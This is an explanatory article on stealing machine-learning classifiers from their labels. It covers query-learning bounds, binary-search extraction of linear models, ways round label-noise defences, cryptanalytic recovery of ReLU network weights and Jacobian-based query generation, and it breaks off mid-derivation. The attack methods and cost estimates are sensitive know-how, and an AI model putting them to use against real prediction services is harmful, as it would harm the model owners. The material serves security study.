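# Copying classifiers from their labels: hard-label and data-free model stealing

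## What it means to copy a classifier from its labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans into healthy and diseased. Companies train classifiers and sell access to them over the internet, so a customer can send an input and receive an answer without having the model. In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. The model under attack is the *victim*, and the attacker's model is the *clone* (also called the student, substitute or surrogate). The *query budget* is the number of inputs the attacker may send.

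Research on the subject has grown quickly. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, collected 97 papers on copying the behaviour of machine-learning models, 47 of which describe attacks on image classifiers. Work on text classifiers, graphs and recommender systems is more scattered.

### From scores to a label, and from labels to a clone

Given an input and K possible classes, a neural network first computes K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

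p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier might give a photograph logits of 3.03 for wolf, 2.46 for husky and 0 for cat. The exponentials are about 20.7, 11.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the *probability vector*, or soft label, (0.62, 0.35, 0.03). The *hard label*, or top-1 label, is only the name of the class with the highest score, here "wolf".

The attacker stores each input together with the victim's answer and uses the pairs as a training set. Training adjusts the clone's weights, a little at a time, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a target vector y and a clone output q is

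H(y, q) = −(y₁ log q₁ + … + y_K log q_K)

This formula takes a vector, so the attacker writes the hard label "class 1" as the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0). All terms but one are then zero, and the loss is −log q₁. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) train their clone this way in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, using the victim's label in place of the true label.

An attacker who receives the whole probability vector can use it as the target instead. This is knowledge distillation, which engineers developed to compress a large model into a small one. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between the two models' outputs, after dividing both sets of logits by a temperature T greater than 1. This flattens the vector and gives the small scores more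 weight in training. At T = 2 the example becomes roughly (0.51, 0.38, 0.11).

### What disappears with the scores

The victim assigned the photograph above a substantial probability of being a husky and very little of being a cat. An attacker who sees only the label "wolf" doesn't get this information. The label would be the same for probabilities of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), where wolf is the clear winner, and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), where the three classes are almost equally likely.

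The loss against a hard label does not reflect errors in how a clone ranks the other classes. Suppose one clone outputs (0.62, 0.35, 0.03) for the photograph and another outputs (0.62, 0.03, 0.35), wrongly swapping the probabilities of the other two classes. Against the hard label, both have a loss of 0.48 (using natural logarithms), so training does not favor either. Against the soft label, the loss is 0.77 for the first clone and 1.56 for the second.

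Training on the hard label would also make a clone that already matches the victim exactly more certain about wolves than the victim is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the clone's logits is q − y, which for this clone is zero under the soft label but (−0.38, 0.35, 0.03) under the hard one. Over many inputs the harm is smaller than this single case suggests, because the victim will label some similar photographs "husky" and the clone can learn the resemblance from those, though it needs more photographs than it would with soft labels.

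A label that names one of K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1.58 bits for three classes, 3.32 for ten and just under 10 for a thousand. Ten thousand labels from a ten-class victim carry at most about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, and less if the attacker could have predicted many of them. That is too little to determine the millions of weights in a modern network. The rest of the information in the clone has to come from the inputs, the design of the network or earlier training, which is why the attacker's data matters so much.

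Label-only answers are still not safe. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper about a defence, treats them as a basic protection that leaks less per response, but it also cites a label-only attack whose clones reached about 93% of the victims' performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Much of the evidence on model stealing comes from these two standard collections of small colour photographs, which have 10 and 100 classes. Direct measurements are needed to show how much an attacker gains by seeing the full vector.

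### What commercial interfaces return

Researchers often justify studying label-only attacks by saying that the setting matches practice. Sanyal and colleagues say that most interfaces return only the top-1 label, while *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) says that "many" do. The current documentation of two large cloud providers does not support this for images.

*DetectLabels* documents the general image-labelling function of Amazon Rekognition, AWS's image-recognition service. Every label comes with a confidence from 0 to 100. In the documented example, a seaside picture returns "lighthouse" at 98.4629, "rock" at 79.2097 and "sea" at 75.061. By default the service drops labels below 55, but the caller can set the cut-off to 0 and receive up to 1,000 labels per image. A confidence with four decimal places could hold almost 20 bits, twice as many as the name of one class among a thousand.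 AWS also documents a confidence with each label for models that customers train on their own images.

Google Cloud's image-annotation service similarly includes an overall score between 0 and 1 with each label in its *AnnotateImageResponse*. Its SafeSearch feature is coarser. It rates an image for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, giving each rating as one of five bands from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as "unknown". Google says it uses bands to keep results stable when it upgrades its models. An attacker still learns more from five bands than from a yes or no.

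These answers differ slightly from the probability vectors in the research papers. One picture can contain both a lighthouse and the sea, so the AWS confidences do not sum to one. An attacker can still train on them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels of access: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the top k labels with their scores, all scores, and the raw logits. The AWS function gives the third level of access, and close to the fourth when the cut-off is 0.

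The evidence for text is thinner and concerns general language models more than dedicated classifiers. Language-model interfaces return text and, optionally, log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's scores for candidate words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, recount how researchers used these numbers to recover a layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, and how providers later restricted the features that had made this possible. Wang and colleagues still describe production interfaces as exposing top-k log-probabilities, and they say that specialised fine-tuned classifiers also sit behind endpoints that return scores. It remains an open question what dedicated text-classification services return, since the documentation of two image services can't answer it.

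The claim that most interfaces hide their scores looks doubtful, at least for images. A better reason to study the label-only setting is that an owner who fears copying can turn the scores off, or distort them without changing the top label. Sanyal and colleagues point out that neither defense affects an attack that never used the scores.

### Why anyone would want a copy

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers into those who want the model for its own sake and those who want it for reconnaissance. The first kind wants to avoid the expense of gathering training data, paying people to label it, searching for a good design and running the training. The victim model in their experiment had been trained on 1 billion Instagram images that no outsider could obtain, so the attacker used ImageNet, a public collection. Using a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 images, they trained a clone on the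 victim's probabilities. It placed the correct class among its top five guesses 84.81% of the time, which was slightly more accurate than the 83.50% the same network reached when trained on ImageNet's own labels for those images.

An attacker doing reconnaissance can practise on the clone before attacking the victim. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small alteration, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. These alterations are much easier to compute when the attacker has the model's weights, and many that fool the clone also fool the victim if the two models are alike. Wang and Luan (2026) write in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a successful copy can also help an attacker recover training data or reconstruct sensitive content from the model's behaviour. Another use is membership inference, which tries to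 establish whether a given person's record was in the training set.

### Accuracy, agreement and chance

The two motives call for different measures of success. A thief who wants a working product cares about *accuracy*, the share of test inputs on which the clone gives the true label. Someone preparing an attack on the victim needs *agreement*, which many papers call fidelity. This is the share of test inputs on which the clone gives the same label as the victim, even when the victim is wrong.

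Ten inputs are enough to pull the measures apart (W is wolf, H husky, C cat):

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | W | W | W | W | H | H | H | C | C | C |
| Victim | W | W | W | H | H | H | H | C | C | H |
| Clone A | W | W | W | W | H | H | W | C | C | C |
| Clone B | W | W | W | H | H | H | H | C | H | H |

The victim is right on eight of ten inputs. Clone A is right on nine, so it is the better classifier, but it matches the victim on only seven. Clone B is right on seven and matches the victim on nine, because it repeats both of the victim's errors.

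If a paper reports only accuracy, readers can work out only a range for how often the clone agrees with the victim. If the victim's accuracy is a and the clone's is b, agreement lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For Clone A, that range is 70% to 90%.

Raw agreement also flatters a clone when one class dominates. If a victim answers "healthy" for 95% of scans, a clone that always answers "healthy" agrees with it 95% of the time and has learned nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

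κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two models kept their class frequencies but answered independently. p_e is calculated by multiplying the two models' frequencies for each class and adding the products. In the table, the victim answers wolf, husky and cat with frequencies 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and Clone A with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so p_e is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.31 and κ is 0.39/0.69, or 0.57. For Clone B, p_e is 0.41 and κ is 0.83. The clone that always answers "healthy" has a κ of exactly 0. Kappa is more familiar as a check on human raters. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare two researchers' classifications of the same 30 studies and found values between 0.71 and 0.94. Oliynyk and colleagues list accuracy, fidelity and transferability as the three common measures in model stealing, but not kappa. Transferability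 is the success of the clone's adversarial examples against the victim. It is hard to compare across papers because the permitted size of the alteration ranges from 0.01 to 0.90 in the studies they tabulate.

It is unrealistic to expect a copy to agree with its victim 100% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues ran extraction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using the victim's exact training set and random seeds, so that only tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware could make the two models differ. The copy still agreed with the victim on only 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and 65.7% of random-noise images. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

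### What the attacker starts with

Attacks differ most in the data they take for granted. The assumptions run roughly as follows:

| The attacker has | What goes to the victim | Real images behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images from the victim's own training distribution, without labels | The victim's own kind |
| Proxy data | Public images, related to the task or not | Whatever is freely available |
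| One seed image per class | The seeds and altered versions of them | K images |
| Synthetic inputs only | Noise, drawn shapes, or the output of a generator trained from nothing | None |
| A pre-trained generator | Images from a public image-making model | Those that trained the generator |

A *generator* is a network that turns random numbers into inputs, usually pictures. *Proxy data* can closely resemble the real data. Raj et al. (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, assume a victim that returns only labels and an attacker who lacks the hospital's scans but can download public ones.

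Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows the value of good inputs. They gave the attacker CIFAR-10's training pictures without the labels and allowed 250 queries. Training on the 250 answers alone produced a clone with 53.35% accuracy, while a method that also learned from the remaining unlabelled pictures reached 87.98% with the same queries. Few attackers outside a laboratory have such pictures.

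*Data-free* means that the attacker lacks the victim's training data, but authors disagree about what else the term rules out. Oliynyk and colleagues found two usages. The stricter one excludes real images at every stage, while the looser one allows a generator to have trained on them beforehand, as long as the clone never does. They adopt the looser usage for their classification but concede that an attack with a public generator relies on real images indirectly. Sanyal and colleagues call their attack data-free although its main version starts from public pictures unrelated to the task. A second version replaces these with overlapping shapes on plain backgrounds.

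The clone's starting weights can also carry information from other data. A network already trained on millions of public photographs needs far less information from the victim than one that starts from random weights. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, nine trained the clone from scratch, seven started from pre-trained weights, two tried both, and 29 do not make clear which they used. Readers of those 29 cannot tell whether a result comes more from pre-training than from the attack.

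## Query-learning theory: how many labels a copy needs

Computer scientists studied copying from labels long before companies sold predictions over the internet. In learning theory, a *membership query* is a request for the label of any input the learner chooses, and researchers usually ask how many queries it takes to identify an unknown function. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that attackers are in this setting when a service returns only labels. For simple classifiers, the theory gives query counts that a reader can check by hand. Working attacks on neural networks use far more labels than might be enough in principle.

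### Binary search on a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, then adds the products and a constant β. It labels the input "positive" if the total, w·x + β, is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Some spam filters work this way. The inputs for which the total is exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line for two features, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more.

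Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published an attack on linear classifiers in 2005. The attacker starts with one positive and one negative input. The straight segment between them crosses the boundary exactly once, so the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After k queries the segment is 2^−k of its original length, so log₂(1/ε) queries locate the crossing to within a fraction ε of that length.

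Suppose the victim has two features and labels a point positive when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 > 0. The point (0, 0) is negative and (1, 0) is positive. A binary search between them queries x₁ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, gets negative, positive, negative and positive, and converges to 2/3. A second search, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), converges to 1/2. The line through (2/3, 0) and (0, 1/2) is 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, which is the victim's boundary.

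The attacker has found the weights only up to a common factor, because (3, 4, −2) and (1.5, 2, −1) give the same label everywhere. Logistic regression turns the total into a probability, and the factor sets how quickly that probability rises on the positive side. The clone can therefore get every label right and still give the wrong probabilities.

With d features, every boundary point supplies one equation, w·x + β = 0. There are d + 1 unknowns, but the common factor is free, so d points fix the hyperplane if they are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in some flat space of lower dimension than the hyperplane. The starting labels show which side is positive. The total is about

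d · log₂(1/ε)

For d = 20 and ε = 0.001, each search takes about 10 queries and the whole attack about 200. An attacker who sees probabilities needs far fewer. In a logistic regression, log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each query gives a linear equation in the unknowns w and β. Tramèr and colleagues showed that d + 1 random queries are then enough to recover all the parameters, which is 21 queries here.

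The figure of 200 leaves out the queries needed to find inputs with opposite labels. It also doesn't account for small errors in the boundary points, which grow into large errors in the hyperplane if the points lie close together. Features with small weights take more queries, because the attacker has to change them a long way before the label changes. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of queries in the Lowd–Meek attack as proportional to d · log(1/(aε)), where a is the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector. If a is 0.01, each search needs about 17 queries instead of 10, and the total rises from 200 to roughly 330.

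### Choosing inputs and taking them at random

Most of the reduction in labels comes from choosing each query based on earlier answers. A *passive* learner receives labels for inputs drawn at random. With a single feature and a threshold between 0 and 1, n random points leave a gap on the order of 1/n around the threshold. Narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random labels, while binary search takes 10.

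For a linear classifier with d features, the number of labels passive learning needs grows as d/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. That gives 20,000 labels for d = 20 and ε = 0.001. Reducing ε tenfold raises the number to 200,000, while binary search needs only about 66 more queries. The comparison is rough because ε is the share of inputs with the wrong label in passive learning, but an error of position in binary search.

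An attacker who must pick queries from a stock of real inputs falls between these cases. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the number of labels such an attacker needs sometimes grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, but that for some target functions it still grows as 1/ε, so choosing which inputs to label helps little.

### Label-only attacks on simple models

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much harder hiding the scores makes the attack. Besides the Lowd–Meek attack, they tried three kinds of *retraining*, in which the attacker collects labelled queries and fits a model of the victim's type to them. Uniform retraining uses random inputs. Line-search retraining uses binary searches to find inputs near the victim's decision boundary. Adaptive retraining fits a first clone to some random queries, then in each later round queries the points where the current clone's predictions are least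 certain.

| Victim | Attack | Average queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Adaptive retraining | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression, several classes | Retraining | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Support vector machine with a curved (RBF) boundary | Adaptive retraining | 2,050 | over 99% |
| Small neural network | Retraining | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data, 98.24% on random inputs |

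The Lowd–Meek attack worked on the two-class logistic regressions but needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as solving equations from the scores. Adaptive retraining did better with small query budgets, but Lowd–Meek did better once there were enough queries for a line search in every dimension. The line search fails if the service itself converts a category such as "married" into yes-or-no features, because the attacker cannot move along those features in small steps. Adaptive retraining did about as well under this restriction as without it.

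Copying a softmax regression model, which extends logistic regression to several classes, took about 100 times as many queries with labels as with scores. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 26,000 queries would still have cost only $2.60.

The neural-network results are harder to extend. Tramèr and colleagues label these two figures as error, though they make sense only as agreement. The budget was 100 queries per parameter, so an average of 108,200 queries implies networks with about 1,080 parameters. At the same rate, a network with ten million parameters would need a billion queries. Choosing queries adaptively also gave little benefit over random inputs for these networks. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested in advance that a network's non-linear boundary might require many more points near it.

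The rate of 100 queries per parameter is a setting of the experiment, and an attacker with other information can use far fewer. For example, Jagielski and colleagues trained a clone largely on unlabelled pictures, and it needed far fewer labels than it had parameters.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later reduced the number of queries needed to copy support vector machines. In each round, their attack generates random points on the attacker's own computer and queries only the one closest to the current copy's decision boundary. On a census dataset it used 48 queries, compared with 10,901 for adaptive retraining, and test accuracy rose from 96.98% to 98.2%. On three other datasets accuracy fell by about three to four percentage points, so part of the reported 5-fold to 224-fold reduction in queries reflects a less accurate copy. They also copied decision trees from labels alone. This took 244,188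 queries on the census data, compared with 18,323 for an attack that relied on the service identifying which leaf of the tree an input had reached.

### A lower limit from counting

No attack could copy the 20-feature classifier to the same precision with many fewer than 200 labels. Suppose the victim is one of N candidate models and each answer is one of K labels. After q queries, the attacker has seen one of at most K^q sequences of answers. If two candidates give the same sequence, the attacker cannot tell them apart, so identifying every possible victim requires K^q ≥ N, or

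q ≥ log₂ N / log₂ K

This minimum holds even for an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. A linear classifier with 20 features has 20 free numbers once the common factor is set aside. If each has 1,000 distinguishable values, the number of possible classifiers, N, is 1000²⁰, and log₂ N is 199.3. With two labels the minimum is 200 queries, so binary search is close to the best possible attack.

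For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each and ten classes, the same calculation gives 32 million divided by 3.32, or about 9.6 million labels. This is the number needed to identify one setting of the weights among all others. An attacker rarely needs to do that, because many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes no output. An attacker who can accept a little disagreement between the clone and the original needs even fewer labels, because one clone is then close enough to many candidates.

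### One positive input in a million

The counting limit can also be far below the number of queries a copy needs. The standard hard case in the theory of membership queries goes back to Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). Suppose, for example, that the inputs are the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) strings of 20 bits and the victim answers "positive" for exactly one of them. There are as many candidate victims as strings, so the counting limit is 20 queries.

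An attacker could reach that limit only if every query eliminated half the remaining candidates, but here a "negative" answer eliminates only the string in the query. In the worst case, the attacker needs 1,048,575 queries, after which the only string left must be the positive one. Trying the strings in random order takes about half as many queries on average.

An attacker who sends no queries can build a clone that always answers "negative". It errs on one string out of 1,048,576, so it agrees with the original on 99.9999% of strings, but its Cohen's kappa is 0, as it was for the clone that labeled every scan healthy. The clone is an excellent copy for someone who needs a good answer for a randomly chosen string, but it doesn't help anyone find the positive string.

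An exact copy matches the victim on every input, while an approximate copy may disagree on some. How often they disagree depends on which inputs are tested, so Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data resembling the training set and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. For softmax regressions, disagreement was lower on the test data, apparently because real examples tended to lie far from the decision boundary.

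Checking an approximate copy takes few queries. If the clone and the victim disagree on a share ε of the inputs from some source, the chance that m random inputs from that source show no disagreement is (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.01 and m = 459 this is just under 1%, so 459 matching answers rule out a disagreement rate of 1% or more with 99% confidence. The all-negative clone would nearly always pass this test. Learning theorists also study *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a complete function and is told whether it is correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial service that answered such queries, so an attacker has to use random checks instead.

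### Extraction as active learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalized the link between model stealing and active learning. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In one version, *query synthesis*, the learner can also invent examples. This works badly with human annotators, who may have to label meaningless inputs, but a classifier behind an interface returns a label for those inputs too.

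In their definition, the attacker knows a class of functions F that contains the victim f*, sends the victim at most q queries, and outputs a clone. The attack is an ε-extraction with confidence γ if, for every possible victim in F, the clone's error is at most ε with probability at least γ. An attacker can run any query-synthesis learner for F unchanged by sending its queries to the victim. If the learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q(ε, δ) queries, the attack is an ε-extraction with confidence 1 − δ and uses the same number of queries.

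It follows that progress in query synthesis is also progress in model stealing, a connection the authors call unavoidable. They add that there may be "no free lunch" for the defender, who might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction. They base this on experiments with particular defences of linear classifiers and leave a fuller investigation to later work. Some victims may still take many queries to copy, because the attack uses as many queries as the learner needs, and for the hidden string that number can exceed a million. The argument also assumes that the attacker knows a class containing the victim.

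Their attacks on linear classifiers needed few queries. For a classifier with 64 features, trained on handwritten digits, 900 queries reduced the distance between the true and copied weight vectors, both scaled to length one, to 0.0001. The formula d · log₂(1/ε) gives about 850 queries. At Amazon's price, 900 queries cost nine cents. On a breast-cancer dataset, the attacks needed 400 queries for the same precision. The Lowd–Meek attack used more than 900 queries there and left a distance of 0.162, although Lowd and Meek did not design it to minimise that distance.

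### When some of the labels are wrong

These counts assume that the victim always returns its own label. An owner might instead return a random wrong one now and then as a defence. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, the description of a data-free attack, give a bound for this situation, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues had proved the same formula earlier. Let φ be the highest probability of a wrong answer on any input, and suppose φ is below 1/2. If a learner needs q queries to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ when all the answers are right, then

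Q = 8/(1 − 2φ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries are enough to reach the same error with probability at least 1 − 2δ when some are wrong.

In the proof, the attacker sends each query r times and keeps the most frequent label. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−r(1 − 2φ)²/8). If this is at most δ/q, the chance of any wrong majority among q queries is at most δ. Solving for r gives 8/(1 − 2φ)² · ln(q/δ) repeats, and multiplying by q gives the formula. The other δ in the success probability accounts for the learner's own chance of failing.

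The linear attack uses 200 queries. If answers are wrong a quarter of the time and δ = 0.01, then 8/(1 − 0.5)² is 32 and ln(20,000) is 9.9, so each query needs about 317 repeats. A 98% chance of success therefore takes about 63,000 queries, more than 300 times as many as without noise. At $0.0001 per query, the attack would still cost only about $6.30.

Better algorithms need far fewer queries. With 40% of labels flipped, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied the 64-feature digit classifier with 36,546 queries, about 41 times the 900 they needed without noise. For the same case, with δ = 0.01, the formula gives about two million.

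Majority voting works only if the victim draws new noise for every repeat. An owner can defeat it by computing the random choice from the input itself, so that a given picture always gets the same wrong label. Sending that picture 317 times then returns the same answer every time, and the vote corrects nothing. The proof and the figure of 63,000 no longer apply.

An attacker can still get round fixed noise by never repeating an input. If the errors on different inputs are independent, a set of distinct queries with fixed errors has the same statistics as one with fresh errors, so any algorithm that uses each input only once keeps its guarantee. Chandrasekaran and colleagues analyse one. It draws random points x₁ to x_m on a sphere, receives labels y_i of +1 or −1, and takes the direction of the sum

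y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m x_m

as its estimate of the weight vector. If every label has the same chance φ of being flipped, the errors multiply the expected sum by 1 − 2φ and leave its direction unchanged. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the expected sum is half as long and still points the right way.

However, the number of queries now grows as d/ε² instead of d · log(1/ε), so it rises much faster as the copy becomes more precise. In experiments on a victim that drew slightly different weights for each query, the attack needed up to about ten thousand queries for an error near 0.1 and about ten million for 0.001. Fixed noise therefore rules out the attack that makes a precise copy with few queries, and leaves one that needs many more but is adequate for a rough copy.

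Averaging would not recover the original label if the errors followed a pattern, for example if the victim mislabeled a whole region of the input space. But an attacker who wants a copy that agrees with the victim has no reason to undo those errors. The same is true of the ordinary mistakes of commercial classifiers, which Pei and colleagues give as part of the motivation for the bound.

### From linear classifiers to ReLU networks

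With unlimited computation, an attacker could treat a neural network much like a linear classifier. They would list every network consistent with the answers so far and query the input on which those networks split most evenly. When good splits exist, about log₂ N labels are enough for N candidate networks. But with a million 32-bit weights, the list begins with 2^32,000,000 entries, which no computer can store or search. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that even analysing how one query changes the set of remaining candidates is very complicated for deep networks. Most attackers instead train a single clone on the answers, and the theory has no comparable guarantee for this approach.

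Cryptographers have found another way to attack fully connected ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network is a linear function of its input and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where it meets a neuron's switching point.

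With three input features, the decision boundary consists of flat facets that meet along straight edges. Each edge lies where one neuron switches on or off. For a neuron in the first layer, the switching points form a plane, w·x + b = 0, and two different edges on that plane are enough to determine it. The attacker then knows the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The size of that factor doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it, but its sign does, because it determines the side of the plane where the neuron is active.

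At EUROCRYPT 2025, Carlini and colleagues claimed that these bends allow an attacker to recover a ReLU network from labels alone in time polynomial in the number of neurons and layers. A label-only attack from the previous year had needed exponential time. In the new method, the attacker collects many points at which the decision boundary bends, groups those that belong to the same neuron, calculates that neuron's weights up to sign, and then determines the sign. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs for any input. In the space of those outputs, the second layer's switching surfaces are flat too, so the attacker can repeat the procedure on that layer.

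The argument works only if every neuron switches between on and off at some input the attacker can find. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this on trained networks with high accuracy and found neurons that stayed on or stayed off across a great many queries. For some neurons, the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so the attacker can leave it out. A *persistent* neuron, which is always on, produces no bend but affects every layer after it. A single persistent neuron can stop the attack, and leaving it out causes errors that spoil the recovery of later layers. Carlini and colleagues had described such neurons as rare.

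Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy called cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on is a linear function, so its effect shows up in the weights that later neurons appear to have. The attacker can estimate this effect from bends in the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting clone may not have the victim's exact weights, but it returns the same outputs as long as the persistent neuron stays on. As with the hidden string, the attacker settles for a copy that fails only on inputs that hardly ever occur. Persistent neurons therefore weaken the claim that an attacker can recover the weights in polynomial time much more than they weaken the threat of a working copy.

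Computing time was another obstacle, because the 2025 attack sorts the bends by neuron by comparing them in pairs, and each comparison involves a slow matrix calculation. Chen, Tang and colleagues (August 2026) replaced this with much faster tests in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Their main experiment attacks a network with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten classes, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. These dimensions give it 17,290 parameters.

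| Layer | Queries | Time with the new method | Time with the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 21 million | 3 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Second | about 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | about 1,480 hours (estimate) |
| Third, 26 of 64 neurons | about 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | about 1,080 hours for 25 neurons (estimate) |

These figures cover the weights without their signs. The first layer has 4,160 parameters, which Chen and colleagues recovered to about 44 binary places. By the counting limit, that precision requires at least 55,000 ten-class labels, so the attack used nearly 400 times the minimum. At $0.0001 per query, the first layer would cost about $2,100 and the second about $180,000. The new method reduces computing time but not the number of queries. A polynomial number of queries can still be far more than an attacker could afford to send to a commercial service.

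Chen and colleagues also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so bends at different positions give information about the same weights. The recovery took about 2.1 billion queries and 12.7 hours.

The signs were the last obstacle to a complete attack on trained networks. The 2025 method finds a neuron's sign by following the decision boundary away from a bend in both directions and comparing how far it can go before a neuron in a later layer switches. It repeats this at 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron. In their tests on trained networks, Carlini and colleagues read the required quantities from inside the model, which a real attacker cannot do. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026)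 infer the sign from the angles between the neuron's weights and the facets on either side of a bend. This usually needs no further queries because the attacker has already measured those facets. With 50 bends per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a network with 128 neurons per layer, excluding neurons that never switched.

Ito and colleagues used this method to carry out the whole attack from labels alone on networks with 16 neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The clones agreed with their victims on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. They describe this as the first complete demonstration on trained deep networks of this type. Carlini and colleagues have since given another complete demonstration, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

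The 98% is agreement on Gaussian noise, which looks like static rather than digits or clothing. Jagielski and colleagues found that agreement on noise can differ greatly from agreement on real pictures, so the 98% does not show how well the clones match their victims on pictures. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout, and that the victim computes with high precision and accepts any real number as an input. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which is much too coarse for a binary search that must locate a bend to many decimal places.

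## Queries near the decision boundary

Recovering a network's weights exactly takes millions or billions of queries, but an attacker can train a clone with only thousands. The attacker can learn more from each query by choosing inputs close to the victim's decision boundary, but doesn't know where that boundary is. Binary search on the victim finds it one point at a time. The attacks described here look for it on the clone instead, because the attacker has the clone's weights and can examine them without querying the victim.

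### How much one label reveals

Suppose a victim takes a single number between 0 and 1 and answers "negative" below some threshold and "positive" above it. The attacker already knows that 0.4 is negative and 0.6 is positive, so the threshold lies between them, and every position in that gap is equally likely. A query at 0.9 can only return "positive". A query at 0.5 is equally likely to return either answer. A query at 0.42 returns "positive" only if the threshold lies in the first tenth of the gap. If an answer is positive with probability p, the information the attacker can expect from it, in bits, is

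H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose an attacker knows that inputs lie on a line and that the classifier's decision boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can already predict the label at 0.9, so querying it provides 0 bits of information. A query at 0.42 provides 0.47 bits on average, and a query at 0.5 provides 1 bit. The best query is the one whose label is hardest to predict, and it generally moves closer to the true boundary as the range of possible boundaries narrows.

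The gradient used to train the clone, q − y, gives a similar result. If the clone already gives a probability of 0.99 to the class that the victim names, the gradient for that class is only −0.01, compared with −0.5 if the clone gives it 0.5. Pei and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for generating inputs that the clone already classifies with high confidence. The victim usually returns the same label for these inputs, so the clone hardly changes. Inputs near the clone's boundary are more likely to get different labels from the two models.

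### Jacobian-based augmentation

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the method on which many later attacks build. They assumed an attacker who sees only labels and knows neither the victim's design nor its training data. They first tried Gaussian noise as queries, but the clones failed to learn from it, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the victim was built for. Their method therefore starts from a few realistic inputs:

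1. The attacker collects a small seed set S₀, for example ten pictures of each digit.
2. The attacker sends the inputs to the victim and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains a clone F from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
4. For each input x, the attacker computes the derivatives of the clone's score for the label that the victim gave x. There is one derivative for each pixel, and together they form one row of the clone's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel.
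5. The attacker moves each pixel by a fixed step λ, up or down according to the sign of its derivative, adds the new input to the set and returns to step 2.

If O(x) is the victim's label and ρ counts the rounds, the update is

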